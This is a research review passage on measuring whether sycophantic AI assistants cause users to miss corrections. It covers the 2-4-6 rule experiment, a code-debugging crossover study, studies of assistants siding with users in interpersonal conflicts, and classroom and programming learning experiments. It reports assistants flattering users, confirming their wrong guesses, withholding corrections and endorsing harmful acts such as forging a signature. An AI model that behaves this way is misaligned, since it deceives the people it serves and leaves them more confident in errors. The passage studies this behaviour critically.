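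A third group that has no relevant conversation is still useful, because approval might stop errors from fading. Suppose belief in a misconception stays at 89 for two months after an assistant approves it. If the belief would otherwise have fallen to 75, the approval has kept it 14 points higher.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

Some puzzles lead most people to the same error, so researchers don't have to find or plant one. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best known of these in 1960. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes how he told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples, which he marked as fitting or not. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of 29 people were right the first time they announced an answer, though 21 eventually got it. People who suspected a rule like "even numbers going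 up by two" tended to propose triples such as 8-10-12, which fit both their guess and the real rule and so couldn't reveal that the guess was wrong.

Batista and Griffiths changed the puzzle so that an AI assistant chose the examples. Their mathematical argument, which the experiment tests, concerns a user who has several possible rules in mind and gives each rule *h* a probability *p(h)*. The user states one of them, and is as likely to state a rule as they think it is to be true. The assistant then produces an example *d* that follows the stated rule, whether or not that rule is correct. The user takes *d* for a fair sample of the truth and updates by Bayes' rule:

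*p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)*, where *p(d)* is the sum of *p(d | h) p(h)* over all the rules.

The user takes *p(d)* to be the chance of seeing example *d*. The assistant does produce *d* that often, because users state each rule *h* with probability *p(h)* and the assistant then picks *d* with probability *p(d | h)*. To average the new belief over all possible examples, we multiply the belief after each example by *p(d)* and add up the results. The two *p(d)* terms cancel, leaving the sum of *p(d | h) p(h)* over all examples. The probabilities of all the examples under one rule add up to 1, so this sum equals *p(h)*, the belief the user started with.

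Suppose the true rule is "even numbers", and 1,000 users each give it a probability of 0.2 and give 0.8 to the wrong rule, "even numbers rising by two". Suppose also that a rising-by-two triple has probability 1 under the wrong rule and 0.1 under the true one. The 800 users who state the wrong rule all see a rising-by-two triple, which raises their belief in the wrong rule to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 0.976. Of the 200 who state the true rule, 20 also see a rising-by-two triple and move to 0.976. The other 180 see a triple that the wrong rule forbids, so their belief in it falls to zero. The average belief in the wrong rule across all 1,000 users is still 0.8.

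An unbiased assistant would draw its examples from the true rule, whatever rule the user had stated. About 900 users would then see a triple that rules out the wrong rule, 100 would see one that seems to support it, and average belief in the wrong rule would fall to about 0.10. With the agreeable assistant, that average is 0.70 higher. A before-and-after comparison of users' average belief would show no loss, even though most of them are now more confident in the wrong rule. A second rising-by-two triple would raise belief in the wrong rule from 0.976 to 0.998 among the users now at 0.976.

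The exact result depends on users stating rules in proportion to their beliefs. If all 1,000 stated the rule they thought most likely, they would all see a rising-by-two triple, and average belief in the wrong rule would go up to 0.976. That would make the loss larger, so the assumption doesn't weaken the argument much. The assumption that users suspect nothing matters more. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), simulated users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic became certain of falsehoods much less often, though some still did.

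Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of an assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat. Everyone began with the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The assistant then showed them a new sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. A final answer counted as right only if it required even numbers and nothing else.

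| Version of the assistant | Sequences it showed | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the user had guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | even numbers that broke the user's guess, such as 2-8-14 for "increases by two" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | its own choice, with instructions to praise the user's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | even numbers that fitted the user's guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
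| Default | its own choice, with no instructions except to run the task | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average with the confirming assistant and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming assistant and by 56.8 with random sequences. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming assistant and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one.

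The results on confidence fit the theory well, but the results on discovery fit it less well. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule less often with confirming than with disconfirming examples. They did, by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. People also found the rule less often with the default assistant than with the disconfirming one, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.043 on a one-sided test). The clear result is the 23.6-point gap between the default assistant and random sequences, but that comparison was exploratory. Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming assistants had equivalent discovery rates, but their test allowed for a difference of up to 11.9 points, which is twice the default assistant's discovery rate.

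Users shown random sequences also did about twice as well as users shown sequences chosen to contradict their guess, and with roughly 100 people in each group, the gap is unlikely to be chance. The reason may be that 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still goes up in equal steps, so users can switch to another rule that is too narrow. A random sequence such as 40-12-26 would rule out many narrow rules at once. If so, an assistant that contradicts users may teach them less than one that ignores their guess and shows them a fair range of cases.

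The confidence figures can mislead because people rated whatever rule they held at the time. Someone who drops a wrong rule rated 85 and adopts the right one at 50 counts as having lost 35 points of confidence. The random-sequence group also lost the most people before the final rating, which makes its average less reliable.

Twice as many people found the rule with the agreeable assistant as with the default one, though that difference could easily be chance. The agreeable assistant was instructed to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, so its users should have done worst if flattery stopped people learning. The choice of examples seems to matter more, which agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the balance of considerations predicted changes in people's decisions better than flattery did. A developer who removed the compliments without changing the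 assistant's choice of examples might achieve little.

The experiment can't rule out an effect of tone, because nobody received praise together with random sequences. Testing for this effect would take four groups, one for each combination of tone (warm or plain) and sequences (random or chosen to fit the guess). The task was also short and abstract, and people had no stake in the rule. Praise might matter more when the error is in an essay someone has spent a month on.

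### Two chatbots and two faulty programs

*Invisible Saboteurs* tested a more realistic task on far fewer people. Bo and colleagues gave 24 undergraduates with basic machine learning knowledge two programs to repair. One predicted people's incomes and the other predicted wine quality, and the researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each. The study was a *crossover*, meaning every student used both chatbots, one for each program, with the order and pairing varied. Comparing students with themselves removes differences in general ability, which helps with such a small sample. But once one chatbot has corrected a student's mistake, researchers can't use that mistake to test what happens when the other chatbot approves it, so the second program needed mostly different errors.

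Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate copy of the model used a guide to the errors in each program to list what the student seemed to believe and misunderstand, then passed the list to whichever chatbot the student was using. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs and never correct them. The other had no instruction either way, and corrected students because it had the list. An ordinary assistant without such a list would probably miss more errors, so the experiment compares an unusually sycophantic chatbot with an unusually well-informed one. Bo and colleagues say the experiment may exaggerate the effect of real sycophancy.

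Students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that a fully repaired program would have shown with the less sycophantic chatbot, and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not clearly different from no improvement. They asked the two chatbots similar proportions of mistaken questions and acted on the advice about equally often, so the difference came from the quality of the advice. The chatbot was available throughout, so this measures performance.

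A quiz before and after each chat comes closer to measuring learning. Students rated 12 statements about the program, such as "the training dataset has outliers", from -100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Initially wrong beliefs improved significantly with the less sycophantic chatbot but not with the more sycophantic one, and initially correct beliefs changed little with either. Students took the second quiz straight after the chat, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasted.

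Students did not always learn from being corrected. One student thought the income program could not be overfitting, which means fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The less sycophantic chatbot explained that the program was overfitting, but the student ignored the suggested fix, kept the belief and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

Most students did not notice that one chatbot was more sycophantic. In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 reported no difference, and another 5 mentioned only differences like formatting or depth of explanation. The remaining 7 described one chatbot as more agreeable or as offering fewer alternatives. Students rated the two about the same for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, but credited the less sycophantic one with giving them more alternative ideas. Some who saw a difference blamed themselves; one thought the sycophantic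 chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions weren't open enough. Each chat lasted only about 15 minutes, and longer use might make the difference easier to spot. Still, people who don't realise that an assistant withheld a correction can't report having missed one, so a study needs to test what they learned rather than rely on their reports.

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1-Chat. The 5.9% discovery rate was therefore measured with a default assistant that people no longer use, and a newer one might choose its examples better or worse. Results from chatbots with fixed instructions should become outdated more slowly, because they concern how people react to approval or correction, whichever model provides it.

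### Scoring by confidence or by count

Bo and colleagues scored the quiz in two ways and got different results. For the first, *confidence-weighted* score, they reversed the sign of ratings for false statements, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief, and averaged all 12. On this score, students ended about 22 points lower with the sycophantic chatbot, after adjusting for their starting scores. This estimate seems to apply mainly to people who seldom used chatbots. For heavy users, the statistical model implies a loss of only about 4 points, though this comparison is uncertain because it divides only 24 people into two groups. The second score counts the statements on which a student leans the right way, and it did not differ significantly between the two chatbots.

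Both results can be right, because the average can rise while the number of correct answers stays the same. Suppose a student rates three true statements at -80, -20 and 10 before the chat, and at -10, -5 and 70 after it. Only one rating is above zero each time, so the count doesn't change, but the average rises from -30 to about 18. The less sycophantic chatbot seems to have had a similar effect. It made students less sure of their errors, but some moved only as far as zero, which still doesn't count as correct.

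The count is closer to the definition of missed correction, because a student who moves from -80 to -10 still holds the error. But it discards information and could easily miss a real effect in a study of 24 people. The confidence-weighted score is more sensitive, but it can rise when nobody has learned anything. If a student is right about eight statements at 40 and wrong about four at -40, the average is 13. Doubling the student's confidence in everything doubles the average without correcting any errors. This probably doesn't explain Bo and colleagues' result, since confidence in the beliefs that were already right barely changed. But the score could easily mislead in a study of approval, which tends to make people surer of themselves.

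Researchers should choose the main score before they see any data. For missed correction, it should be the share of initial errors that people no longer hold. Researchers should report confidence in the remaining errors separately. In the p-value study, they would first count how many students have stopped using the 4% definition, then ask the rest how sure they are of it.

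## Measuring missed correction in personal and moral questions

Researchers know the 4% definition is wrong, so they can count how many students drop it. When a user describes a quarrel or a life decision, they have no answer key for what the user should have learned. Suppose Nadia missed her brother's birthday dinner because of a work deadline, and he has stopped answering her messages. She asks an assistant whether she did anything wrong, but leaves out that she didn't tell him she would miss the dinner until an hour after it began. If the assistant says she did nothing wrong, a researcher can't tell from the chat whether she missed a correction.

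### Substitutes for an answer key

One substitute for the truth is the verdict of many readers. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and readers post verdicts and vote on them. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the verdict in the top comment, collecting 2,000 posts where it was against the poster and 2,000 where it was in the poster's favour. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. The human verdict was that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

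Readers know only what the poster tells them, so Nadia's readers would probably decide she was not at fault. A verdict against the poster is better evidence, because readers reached it from the poster's own account. Even then, readers may have been closely divided, which the top comment alone wouldn't show, and that comment reflects the norms of one forum.

The other person's account can supply what the user left out, but Nadia's brother has his own side to defend. Researchers who can't reach him could rewrite her question from his point of view and see whether the assistant clears him too. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the example of a teenager who asks about getting angry at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother who asks about going out. The test counts clearing both as a contradiction, so nobody needs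 to decide who was right. But both answers can be correct, since the mother may be entitled to an evening out and the teenager to some annoyance. The test also examines only the assistant, so it can't show what either user learned.

Researchers can ask people after a chat whether they are willing to apologize, but this measure counts every apology as an improvement. In a hypothetical study with two groups of 200 people, 100 people in each group were at fault in a quarrel and 100 weren't. After talking to a validating assistant, 30 of those at fault and 10 of the others are willing to apologize. In the group that talks to a critical assistant, 50 of those at fault and 30 of the others are. Willingness to apologize is 20 percentage points higher with the critical assistant, but half of the extra apologies come from people who weren't at fault.

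People's later actions matter more than their intentions, but actions also depend on pride, opportunity and the other person. Nadia's brother might phone first, or she might apologize to keep the peace while still thinking she did nothing wrong. Her own judgment a month later can also mislead. If the assistant's approval convinced her, she will still believe she was right, and her satisfaction will look like evidence that the approval did no harm. People may also judge a decision such as leaving a job by how it turned out, which depends partly on luck.

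### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people, starting with 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. GPT-4o classified whether each reply endorsed or rejected the user's action. Among replies that explicitly did one or the other, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher.

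The paper's summary gives the overall result as "49% more often", which sounds like a relative increase. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, argues that it means percentage points, and the figures support this. A rate 48 points above 39% is 87%, whereas a rate 48% higher in relative terms would be 58%. The typical model took an explicit position on 885 of the 3,027 questions, so the percentages describe under a third of its replies. When Cheng and colleagues counted the remaining replies in other ways, they report, models still endorsed users much more than people did.

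On 2,000 Reddit posts with verdicts against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human verdicts sided with the poster 0% of the time, but only because the researchers chose the posts on that basis. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto paperwork. These tests ran between March and August 2025 on models that companies have since replaced, so the rates may no longer hold.

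### Conviction and willingness to make amends

The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts where readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o hadn't. They read a reply that either endorsed the poster's conduct or agreed with the readers, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns.

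Everyone then rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7, and how much they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with validation.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
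| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, these differences amount to a 25% increase in people's belief that they were right and a 10% decrease in their willingness to repair. Neither a warm tone nor the label detectably changed these two ratings. The validating replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the differences. If the assistant discusses only Nadia's deadline, she is unlikely to wonder when her brother learned she wasn't coming.

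People in the live chat nevertheless rated the validating model's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Their preference is therefore a poor measure of what they learned.

Lowering trust in the assistant may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict with a validating version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust, but had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. Every group talked to the validating model, so the experiment can't show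 what a correction would have achieved.

### Opinions and self-regard

Political opinions have no answer key either, so researchers have measured whether validation strengthens those opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people either discussed gun control with a validating, disagreeing or uninstructed version of GPT-4o, or chatted about owning dogs and cats. They rated their opinion and certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

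Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeing one made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The uninstructed model did not make opinions significantly more extreme. These small changes show that the chatbots influenced people, but not that anyone missed a correction, because an extreme opinion isn't necessarily mistaken.

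The third experiment tested the effect of validation separately from that of information. When the chatbots supplied facts, people ended up with more extreme opinions after validation than after disagreement, but there was no detectable difference when the chatbots supplied none. This fits the earlier evidence that what an assistant leaves out matters more than its praise.

Rathje and colleagues also found that validating chatbots led people to rate themselves higher relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. These ratings are easier to check for accuracy, because a representative group can't be more intelligent than average as a whole. If the group's average rating is already too high and a chat raises it further, the group's view of itself has become less accurate. This doesn't show which individuals are wrong, and some may have underrated themselves before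 the chat.

### Three weeks of advice

These experiments measured effects right after the chat, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies with 3,075 people in total, including one that followed 1,364 adults for three weeks. In the three-week study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a validating, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. The topics concerned possibly unwise behavior, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical approval could do harm.

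All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. Because an ordinary model tends to affirm the user, the researchers made the neutral assistant by adding a second step that removed affirming language from its replies. The main comparisons are between the validating and neutral assistants, which separates the effect of affirming people from the effect of challenging them.

After each conversation, people rated how understood and how certain they felt, among other things. Every week they rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the assistant and from people close to them, and how satisfied they were with their social interactions. Surveys at the start and end measured *intellectual humility* (readiness to accept that one may be wrong), how understood people felt by others, and how they rated themselves.

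People still preferred friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the validating assistant than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted. Satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 with the validating assistant and 5.70 with the neutral one, though both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. Both groups felt increasingly understood by the assistant over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with validation. Neither intellectual humility (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations) nor certainty differed detectably between the groups.

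None of this shows whether people corrected a mistake. The closest measure is humility, and validation had no detectable effect on it. But validation could also lead people to miss later corrections. In another of the five studies, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a validating or neutral assistant and then thought about discussing it with someone close to them. After validation, they felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected that being understood would take more effort (by 0.18). Nadia, for example, might not call the friend who would have asked, "When did you tell your brother?" The study didn't measure whether people skipped the conversation, so this is a guess.

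### Objections and replies

All the results on repairing a conflict concern intentions, and people often don't do what they intend. The messages that participants wrote in the imagined conflicts come a little closer to action. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of messages apologized or admitted fault after the critical reply, compared with 50% after the validating one. But the messages were never sent, so participants risked nothing by writing them. The effect on willingness to repair was also only about a third as large for people's own conflicts as in the first experiment with imagined ones, and the effect on what people actually do may be smaller still. Some evidence suggests that AI advice does affect behaviour, though it also relies on people's own reports. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health,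 careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

Another objection is that the comparison model was hostile. Its instructions, quoted in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap between the two models could therefore come entirely from criticism making people less sure they were right, with validation having no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Approval can sound neutral. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, and the model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

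Rathje and colleagues' control group shows that validation and disagreement can both influence people, at least on politics. The team that ran the three-week study also ran an experiment on personal conflicts with 1,099 people. Compared with a neutral assistant, one conversation with a validating assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that much of the effect they found may come from the critical model. The critical model would still be a fair comparison for missed correction if its criticism was deserved.

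Critics can also object that readers' verdicts aren't necessarily correct. In a letter to *Science* that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Shaoshuai Meng argued that online comments may not represent ordinary social life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that people often see an assistant as a neutral outsider, so outsiders with no stake in the conflict are a reasonable comparison. They added that judgments from paid online workers gave similar results, and that it is an open question how friends would compare. This reply defends the claim that assistants take the user's side more than strangers do, but it doesn't show that the strangers are right, since they heard only one person's account of the quarrel.

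Finally, some people deserve validation. In all four imagined conflicts, the verdict had gone against the poster, so a critical reply was at least plausibly a correction. In the live chat, nobody judged who was at fault, and everyone who used the critical model got disapproving replies. Some of the people who became less sure of themselves may have been right. The live chat therefore shows that an assistant can influence how people see their own quarrels. The imagined conflicts are closer to a test of missed correction, but they involve no real relationship.

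People may also need comfort whether or not they were at fault. *Social Sycophancy* found emotional validation in 76% of models' replies and 22% of people's, but a reply can tell Nadia that her brother's silence must hurt without approving of what she did. *FIGS* (2026) tested three common measures of sycophancy that ignore this distinction, using cold replies written to score low on them. The replies passed, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave the support the situation warranted.

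### Asking both people

A better study would recruit pairs of people, such as siblings or flatmates, who have recently had a minor quarrel, and exclude any pair where one person seems afraid of the other. Before either talks to the assistant, both would privately describe what happened, what they mind most, and what they think the other person minds most. Nadia might write that her brother minds her absence, while he writes that he minds hearing about it so late. Researchers could then use his answer to check part of what she needs to learn.

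One panel of readers would see only the user's account, and another would see the other person's as well. If both panels find that the user did something wrong, an assistant could have recognised it from what the user wrote. If only the second panel does, the assistant could not have known, but it could have asked. If neither does, the user deserves validation. Researchers should separately analyse cases on which the readers disagree.

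The researchers would then randomly assign one person in each pair to an ordinary assistant, a neutral one, a correcting one or none. The correcting assistant should ask about the other person's side, point out any fault it finds, and say so when the user did nothing wrong. With enough pairs, researchers could also test different degrees of validation. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) provides a scale from challenging the user to glorifying their perspective.

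Two weeks later, the researchers would ask both people separately whether anyone apologized, what for, and what has changed since. The other person should not know which assistant the user had. The researchers would also ask the user again, without an assistant's help, what the other person minded most. The main result would be the share of users at fault who had acknowledged that fault to the other person. If 45 in 100 do so after using the correcting assistant and 25 in 100 after using the ordinary one, the missed correction is 20 percentage points. If apologies among users who did nothing wrong also rise from 5 in 100 to 15 in 100, the researchers should report that as a drawback of the correcting assistant.

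Pairs who agree to take part probably get along better than most people who have just quarrelled. Nadia's brother, for example, might refuse. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting pairs in advance and asking them to report their next disagreement, although some would still drop out when it came.

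## Randomizing assistance and testing people in the same session

When a task has right answers, as in algebra or programming, researchers can run a learning experiment in an hour or two. Everyone first takes a short, unaided *pretest*. The researchers then randomly assign people to practise with or without an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone takes an unaided test on similar problems.

Scores during practice show only the *availability effect*, which is how much performance differs with and without the assistant at the time. The unaided test comes closer to measuring learning. Because assignment was random, the difference between the groups' average test scores estimates the average effect of access to the assistant during practice.

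This estimate has limits. Some people with access never use the assistant, but they still count in the assistant group because dropping them would undo the random assignment. People who have just lost access to the assistant may also try less hard, which lowers their scores even if they learned as much. And a test taken minutes after practice doesn't measure what people will remember next week.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

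Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment like this with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with only their textbook and notes or with one of two chatbots. The school had already placed pupils in classes at random, except for the honours classes, which the main analysis left out. The researchers adjusted for each pupil's grades from the previous year instead of giving a pretest.

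Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and usually gave the solution when pupils asked for it. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The table gives average marks out of 100, calculated from the estimates in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

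| Help during practice | Practice | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no detectable difference) |

The practice marks alone would have made both chatbots look like a great success. The size of the loss on the exam depends on the analysis. The simple comparison of averages that the researchers preregistered gives a loss of 3.5 marks, or about 11%, instead of 5.4 marks.

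After each exam, the researchers asked the pupils how they had done and how much they had learned. Those who had used GPT Base did worse than the control group but didn't think they had, and those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group but thought they had done better. If the researchers had relied on a survey, they would have missed the harm from GPT Base and credited GPT Tutor with a benefit it didn't have.

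GPT Base also gave the right answer only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it each practice problem ten times. Pupils did worse in practice on the problems it reasoned badly about, but not detectably worse on the matching exam problems. This suggests that they copied its answers without thinking much about them, rather than absorbing its faulty reasoning. Current models would make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did, but if copying caused the loss, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

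The experiment can't show how much of the 5-mark exam gap between the two chatbots' users came from correcting pupils' mistakes. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had instructions to point out mistakes, but it also withheld solutions, asked pupils to show their work, and was given the right answers.

### A programming library that was new to everyone

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned 26 to work with an assistant that could write all the code and 26 to work without one. Both groups had instructions and could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

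Developers who had used the assistant didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 67% for the others. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, but the difference they report, 4.15 marks out of 27, is about 15 percentage points.

This 17% and the 17% from Turkey are calculated differently. The Turkish figure is a relative fall, from 32.1 marks to 26.7, which is about 5 percentage points. The developers' figure is the gap in percentage points between 67% and 50%, which is a relative fall of about 25%. In percentage points, the developers' gap is about three times as large.

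The developers without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think that dealing with errors helped the control group learn. This group was also getting corrections, because Python reports many errors as soon as someone runs the program, whereas a student with the 4% belief gets no error message.

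Shen and Tamkin had difficulty keeping the control group from using AI. In two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the control group used it anyway, the second time despite stricter warnings. They then switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rule. If a quarter of the control group practises with AI and loses as much from it as the AI group does, a true gap of 16 points shrinks to 12, so studies that only ask people not to use AI may underestimate the loss.

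### Leaving people out after assignment

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The first two used almost the same task but gave quite different estimates, and the main reason may be how the researchers decided whose results to exclude.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had been given each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for the control group, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. They also skipped more of them (20% vs. 11%).

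Before making this comparison, Liu and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, because they wanted to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people with the assistant could pass this filter by copying its answers. As a result, the exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the assistant group, which left the weakest people in the assistant group but not in the control group.

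This could account for most of the gap. If the people removed from both groups would have solved 10% of the test problems, including them would lower the control group's average from 73% to about 57% and the assistant group's from 57% to about 56%, shrinking the gap from 16 points to less than 2. So the size of the gap can depend heavily on 47 people, though the 10% is a guess and a higher figure would leave more of the gap.

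Liu and colleagues point out this problem and designed their second experiment to avoid it. They gave 667 people three easy fraction problems before anyone had an assistant, and excluded those who solved none. This and the attention check removed 11.7% of the assistant group and 12.9% of the control group. This time the control group also had a sidebar. It showed worked solutions to the pretest problems and disappeared before the test, as the assistant did. Without that sidebar, people with the assistant might have done worse partly because their screen had suddenly changed.

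The gap shrank to 6 points, with the assistant's users solving 71% and the control group 77% (d = -0.19). The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could have been chance. The researchers changed both the exclusions and the sidebar, so we can't tell how much each mattered. The margins of error around the two estimates overlap, but the second estimate deserves more trust, and it is less than half the size of the first.

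The third experiment tested reading comprehension with practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. After one pretest question and five practice questions, 168 people took a three-question test without the assistant. Those who had used the assistant earlier got 76% right and skipped 8% of the questions, while the control group got 89% right (d = -0.42) and skipped 1%. Adults are unlikely to learn much about reading from five practice questions, so the gap in scores probably reflects reduced effort more than lost learning. Participants in these experiments received a flat fee and could skip problems without penalty.

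Here are the five results in the same units. The Turkish gap in standard deviations is the 5.4 marks divided by the standard deviation of marks in the control group.

| Experiment | Gap in percentage points | Relative fall | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | 5 | 17% | 0.19 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 17 | 25% | 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first version | 16 | 22% | 0.42 |
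| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second version | 6 | 8% | 0.19 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 13 | 15% | 0.42 |

The Turkish experiment and the improved fractions experiment found almost the same loss in points and in standard deviations. The relative fall was twice as large in Turkey only because the exam there was much harder, so a similar number of points was a bigger share of the average mark.

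### Comparing people by how they used the assistant

At the end of the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the assistant's group how they had used it.

| Group | People | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |
| Used it for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Had it but did not use it | 37 | 89% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% |

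The 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers could easily come from differences between the people who chose each, rather than from harm done by asking for answers. People who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher on the test problems than the control group, though both groups had practised without AI. The most likely explanation is that people who choose to do without help tend to be better at fractions or more willing to work at them.

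The groups' pretest scores didn't differ significantly, but three easy problems can't measure much about ability, and even less about patience. The control group presumably included the same kinds of people, but researchers can't identify them for a fair comparison because nobody in that group had an assistant to use or ignore.

Researchers can still estimate the average effect on those who used the assistant. If having it on the screen made no difference to the 12% who ignored it, the whole 6-point gap came from the other 88%, whose scores must have fallen by about 7 points on average (6 divided by 0.88). This calculation preserves the random assignment because it starts from the gap between the full groups. To find out whether hints are better than answers, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that gives one or the other.

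Shen and Tamkin face the same difficulty with far fewer people. They used screen recordings to sort the developers who had AI into six styles of use, with two to seven people in each and average quiz scores from 24% to 86%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and the four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. The 86% average comes from only two people, who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood it.

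The lowest score came from four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their code or confirm that it was right. An assistant might approve a mistake when asked to check code. But weaker programmers probably ask for more checks, and four people are too few to show how asking for them affects scores.

### A help button that reduced practice

Access to an assistant can also change how much people practise. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a study by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of over 200 chess students in a 12-week training programme. According to the researchers' *Research platform overview*, all students played against a chess program set to their level and got automatic alerts at critical moments. The researchers randomly assigned some students to also have a button for requesting further help, including the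 best next move.

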